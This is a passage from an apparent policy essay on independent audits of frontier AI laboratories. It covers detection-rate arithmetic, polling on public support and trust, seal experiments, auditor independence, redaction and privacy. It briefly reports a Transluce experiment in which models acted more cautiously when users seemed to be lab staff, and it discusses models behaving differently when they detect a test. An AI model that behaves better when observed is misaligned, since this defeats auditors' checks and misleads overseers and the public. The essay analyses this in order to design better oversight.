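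The same could happen at an AI laboratory. Its auditor might confirm that the risk committee met every month and approved every test, without learning that the tests were too easy to reveal anything dangerous. But Power described only a tendency. In Gujarat, pollution fell once auditors no longer depended on the factories and someone repeated the auditors' measurements.

Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to give "justified confidence" even to people who are strongly sceptical of AI companies, which is close to O'Neill's aim. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because many details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. They are right, but this means the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

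### How much to believe a clean report

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 developers have a serious failing, such as a safeguard that doesn't work. An auditor examines all 100 and never raises a false alarm. If p is the share of developers with a failing and d the share of failings that the auditor finds, the chance that a developer with a clean report has a failing is

p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

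| | Auditor finds 60% of failings | Auditor finds 20% of failings |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with a serious failing | 30 | 30 |
| Failings found | 18 | 6 |
| Clean reports | 82 | 94 |
| Clean reports for developers with a failing | 12 | 24 |
| Chance of a failing after a clean report | 15% | 26% |

A clean report from the thorough audit lowers the risk from 30% to 15%. One from the weak audit barely changes it, yet the two reports could read the same. Readers can't tell how much to trust a clean report without knowing the audit's detection rate, which auditors of AI laboratories don't yet know themselves. If the failing is that the framework is too lax, a compliance auditor won't report it, and a clean report leaves the risk at 30%.

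To bring the risk down to 5%, an auditor would have to find about 88% of failings. Adding a second auditor who also finds 60%, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would lower the risk from 15% to about 6%. Two auditors are much less useful if they miss the same failings. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be working for. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but a model that behaved better for every auditor would lower all their detection rates.

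One bad laboratory may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If six leading developers each have a 30% chance of a serious failing, and the failings are unrelated, the chance that at least one has a failing is 88%. That chance falls to 61% if all six receive clean reports from the thorough auditor, but only to 83% if the reports come from the weak auditor. A clean report can help someone choose between two chatbots, but six clean reports should be much less reassuring to someone worried about the whole industry.

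Outsiders could also use these numbers to check the auditors. The thorough auditor should issue a bad report about 18% of the time. If six laboratories had three audits each, all 18 reports would come back clean by chance less than 3% of the time, assuming the reports are independent. A clean record would suggest that either the laboratories are much safer than assumed or the auditors are missing a lot. New York's hiring audits, which almost never published a poor result, should have raised the same suspicion.

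### Support for audits

Large majorities of Americans want outside checks on AI. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 adults in California between 27 June and 24 July 2025. Of these, 77% wanted the government to require AI companies to run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. The survey statement combined these two duties and didn't mention an outside tester, so respondents who wanted companies to test themselves could also agree.

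Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 American adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June 2026 supported requiring "independent, third-party review" of the most powerful systems before deployment. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, a large majority favoured making companies meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

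The same surveys found little trust in the companies or, where they asked, in the government.

| | What respondents wanted | Whom they trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus and colleagues, California, summer 2025 | 77% wanted required safety tests and a plan | 59% did not trust companies to protect their personal data |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 89% wanted independent review before deployment | To judge a model's safety, 30% trusted the government more and 14% Anthropic; 56% didn't know enough to choose |
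| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 91% thought guardrails for AI were important | 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies |

The two columns are consistent, because people who distrust a company have good reason to want someone to check it. Diners may support restaurant inspections because they distrust the kitchens, and they still won't eat at a restaurant that fails. Support for audits is therefore not evidence that audits create trust, and it may even be strongest among people who trust the companies least. To find out how audits affect trust, researchers would have to compare people who had seen an audit's results with similar people who had not.

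The size of the majority depends on how the question is worded. When Verasight asked whether respondents supported or opposed independent review, they supported it by about eight to one. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from an institute that campaigns for AI regulation, asked voters to choose between voluntary and required government review, and they preferred required review by nearly three to one. This is still a clear majority, but many people who like the idea of a review seem content to leave it voluntary.

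Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the companies themselves; respondents could evidently choose more than one. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans' top three choices for who should determine how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies fourth. The institute campaigns for strict rules, which may have affected its results, but Gallup's respondents also preferred independent experts to companies.

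These answers are probably a little too favorable to independent experts, because the poll question doesn't give the expert an employer, client or political party, and a real auditor has at least one of these. The 72% probably reflects enthusiasm for an ideal that no auditor will fully meet.

A report from an auditor licensed by the American government might do little to reassure people in other countries, even if the audit was excellent. Pew Research Center polled people in 25 countries in the spring of 2025. In the median country, 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

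### Experiments with seals and labels

Experiments are better evidence because they show people a certificate and measure what happens. Two studies of labels for AI products reached different results.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about situations in which they might use AI. Labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, and the effect was larger when the stakes were higher. However, the interviews suggest that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than doubts about how well the AI performed. Audits of frontier laboratories mostly concern doubts about performance.

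*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally made no difference to participants' trust in an AI system. Seals did increase trust among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. This second result is more useful to lawmakers because it suggests that people extend their existing trust in the certifier to the product. A seal from a new, unknown audit firm may therefore add very little trust.

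Neither study concerned a frontier laboratory or a long audit report, and both measured survey reactions to a label rather than decisions with real consequences. Neither established whether the trust was warranted. A label that raises trust in every product carrying it may promote those products without helping people judge which ones deserve trust.

A more useful experiment would give each participant a clean or a critical report on the same laboratory, based on either a thorough or a shallow audit. If participants trusted the laboratory equally after both clean reports, the audits would be producing comfort in Power's sense. If the clean report from the thorough audit raised trust much more than the one from the shallow audit, participants would be using the evidence. Illinois could run this test with mock reports before 2028 and use the results to decide what the public summaries should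 contain.

A simple comparison of polls before and after the first Illinois audits would be harder to interpret. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults. The first audits could easily coincide with another, unrelated swing.

### Why people might distrust the auditors

Auditors depend on the laboratories for fees and access, which gives the public a reason to doubt their reports. If the auditor in the example found 60% of failings but reported only half of those it found, a clean report would leave a 23% chance of a failing instead of 15%. The public can't tell whether an auditor is withholding failings, so a sensible reader would discount even an honest auditor's report.

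CalMatters reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 that suggests a partial remedy. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, and they want companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. If one group wrote a gentle report to please the company, another might contradict it. But groups with the same kind of contract could all still fear losing access, so the letter's demand for disclosure of conflicts of interest also matters.

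Redactions raise a similar doubt. Under Dario Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. According to Krywko, the auditor Maurice Chiodo thinks a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

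Chiodo goes too far, because some findings would help an attacker. The weakness in Amodei's rule is that the company applies it. If an auditor finds that an outsider could steal the model's weights through a certain server, the finding is both unfavourable and sensitive, so the company could remove it with a good excuse. It would be better for someone else to approve each redaction. The auditor could also say publicly whether the missing passages would change a reader's overall judgement. A reader who learned that a serious security problem remained unfixed would know enough to be cautious, without knowing which server to attack.

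### An incident after a clean audit

A laboratory with a clean report will eventually have a serious incident. In the example, even the thorough auditor gives clean reports to 12 developers with serious failings, so an accident at one of them wouldn't prove that the auditor had been careless. Few people would accept that on the day of the accident, especially if the company had used the report in its advertising.

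A missed disaster would also damage trust in audits of other laboratories. Arthur Andersen's other clients left after Enron, although most of them had done nothing wrong. If three firms audited all the leading AI laboratories and one firm missed a disaster, the public would have reason to doubt roughly a third of the audit reports, and might well doubt the rest.

Auditors could reduce the shock by stating precisely what they checked. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Suppose an auditor finds in March that an AI agent can't make payments without a person's approval. In June the company connects the agent to a new payment system, and the finding lapses. If the agent then empties a customer's account in July, the accident doesn't contradict the March report. But customers would need to know in June that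 the finding had lapsed, so the notice should appear wherever the company advertises the audit.

If audit findings expired whenever the audited system changed, audit reports would be more accurate but probably less reassuring. A laboratory that changes its systems every week might have few findings still in force by the end of the year. People would be right to trust that laboratory less, but it might respond by asking its auditor for vaguer findings that never expire.

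### Distrust of the state

Licensing auditors or paying them from public funds would make them less dependent on the laboratories, but the public would then have to trust the government. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, and two thirds thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were about evenly divided. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a second poll, of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Respondents tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves and wanted them to share the responsibility with the government.

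Democrats and Republicans disagree less about AI safety rules than about who should be in charge of them. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

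Trump has also made AI risk a partisan issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), an opinion column, quotes a post in which he blamed an "AI Hoax" on the radical left. Voters who believed him would probably dismiss a warning from an auditor licensed by California's Democratic government, and voters who distrust him might dismiss a clean report from an auditor licensed by his Commerce Department. If the seal experiment is a good guide, each licence would mainly reassure people who already trusted the government that issued it.

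Lawmakers could have members of both parties appoint the body that licenses auditors, and give the body's members fixed terms that outlast a single administration. This would make it harder for a governor or president to remove an auditor over an unwelcome finding. People could check these safeguards for themselves, which would give them a reason to trust the audits, though it wouldn't convince those who distrust both parties.

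### Fear of surveillance

Some people may fear government audits more than the laboratories being audited. In the California survey, 76% were uncomfortable with the government using their personal information, compared with 63% for technology companies and 72% for partnerships between the two. The survey also found that 81% were concerned about the use of AI for government surveillance and data collection. It didn't ask about governments inspecting AI companies, so these figures don't measure opposition to audits, but they suggest that many people would be suspicious if the government asked for access to a chatbot company's records.

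Suspicion that audits invade privacy is reasonable for some checks and not others. Counting the chips used in a training run reveals nothing about anyone's private life, but an auditor who reads a sample of customers' conversations could learn about their illnesses, debts and political opinions. Auditors may increasingly want such samples, because a model can behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Chiodo argues that an auditor has to sample a model's behavior when it has no indication that it is being observed, and that is easiest in real use.

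Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that reading random conversations would help auditors anticipate new problems. If he is right, the loss of privacy could outweigh the benefit. Auditors could first try realistic invented users, and read real conversations only when they have a specific question they can't answer that way. They could read those conversations on the company's servers, with names removed, and take away only counts and findings.

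Promises of good conduct may not be enough, because a later government could want the same access for other purposes. An audit law should bar officials from using customer data obtained in an audit for immigration, tax or ordinary criminal cases, and should let customers sue if they do. Public suspicion of federal monitoring already has some political support. Lau and colleagues report that, in the new Congress, Democrats and outside groups plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. The government would make a more convincing case to the public for closer monitoring of AI companies if it also accepted outside checks on itself.

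### Do ordinary people need to trust the report?

Supporters of audits can reply that most people will never read an audit report and don't need to. Few people read a bank's audited accounts, but depositors still benefit if regulators and investors do. Brundage and colleagues write mainly about users, investors, insurers and policymakers, and they want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI for fields such as health and defence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues similarly expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before allowing its deployment. Verasight's results give this reply some support, since more than half of respondents felt unable to choose between the government and Anthropic as a judge of a model's safety.

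Informed readers such as insurers might use audits better than ordinary customers do. Suppose a serious failing has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100 million insured loss. If a company has a 30% chance of such a failing, its insurer expects to pay $3 million a year without an audit. A clean report from the thorough auditor lowers that to about $1.5 million, while one from the weak auditor lowers it only to about $2.6 million. The insurer therefore has more than $1 million a year at stake in telling the two auditors apart. It can also demand the unredacted report before it agrees to insure the company, which an ordinary customer can't do.

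This is the strongest argument for expecting audits to create well-placed trust, but informed readers can make mistakes too. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Many investors who relied on those ratings were professionals with large sums at stake.

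Insurers and buyers also have narrower interests than the public. An insurer that caps its cover at $100 million loses no more in a $10 billion disaster than in a $100 million one, so it has little reason to pay for a search for the worst risks. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether it will harm patients, and may care much less whether the same model helps someone attack a power grid. Officials are supposed to care about the wider risks, but they answer to voters, most of whom say they distrust the people running AI companies and doubt the government's ability to control the technology.

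Voters would therefore need evidence about auditors that they can judge without understanding the models. A public record could list each auditor's reports, how many were critical, whether the company fixed the problems, and what the auditor later turned out to have missed. Brundage and colleagues similarly call for independent analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, with public results. But six laboratories audited once a year would generate only 60 reports in a decade. Repeating a random sample of the auditors' individual tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would produce hundreds of results in the first year.
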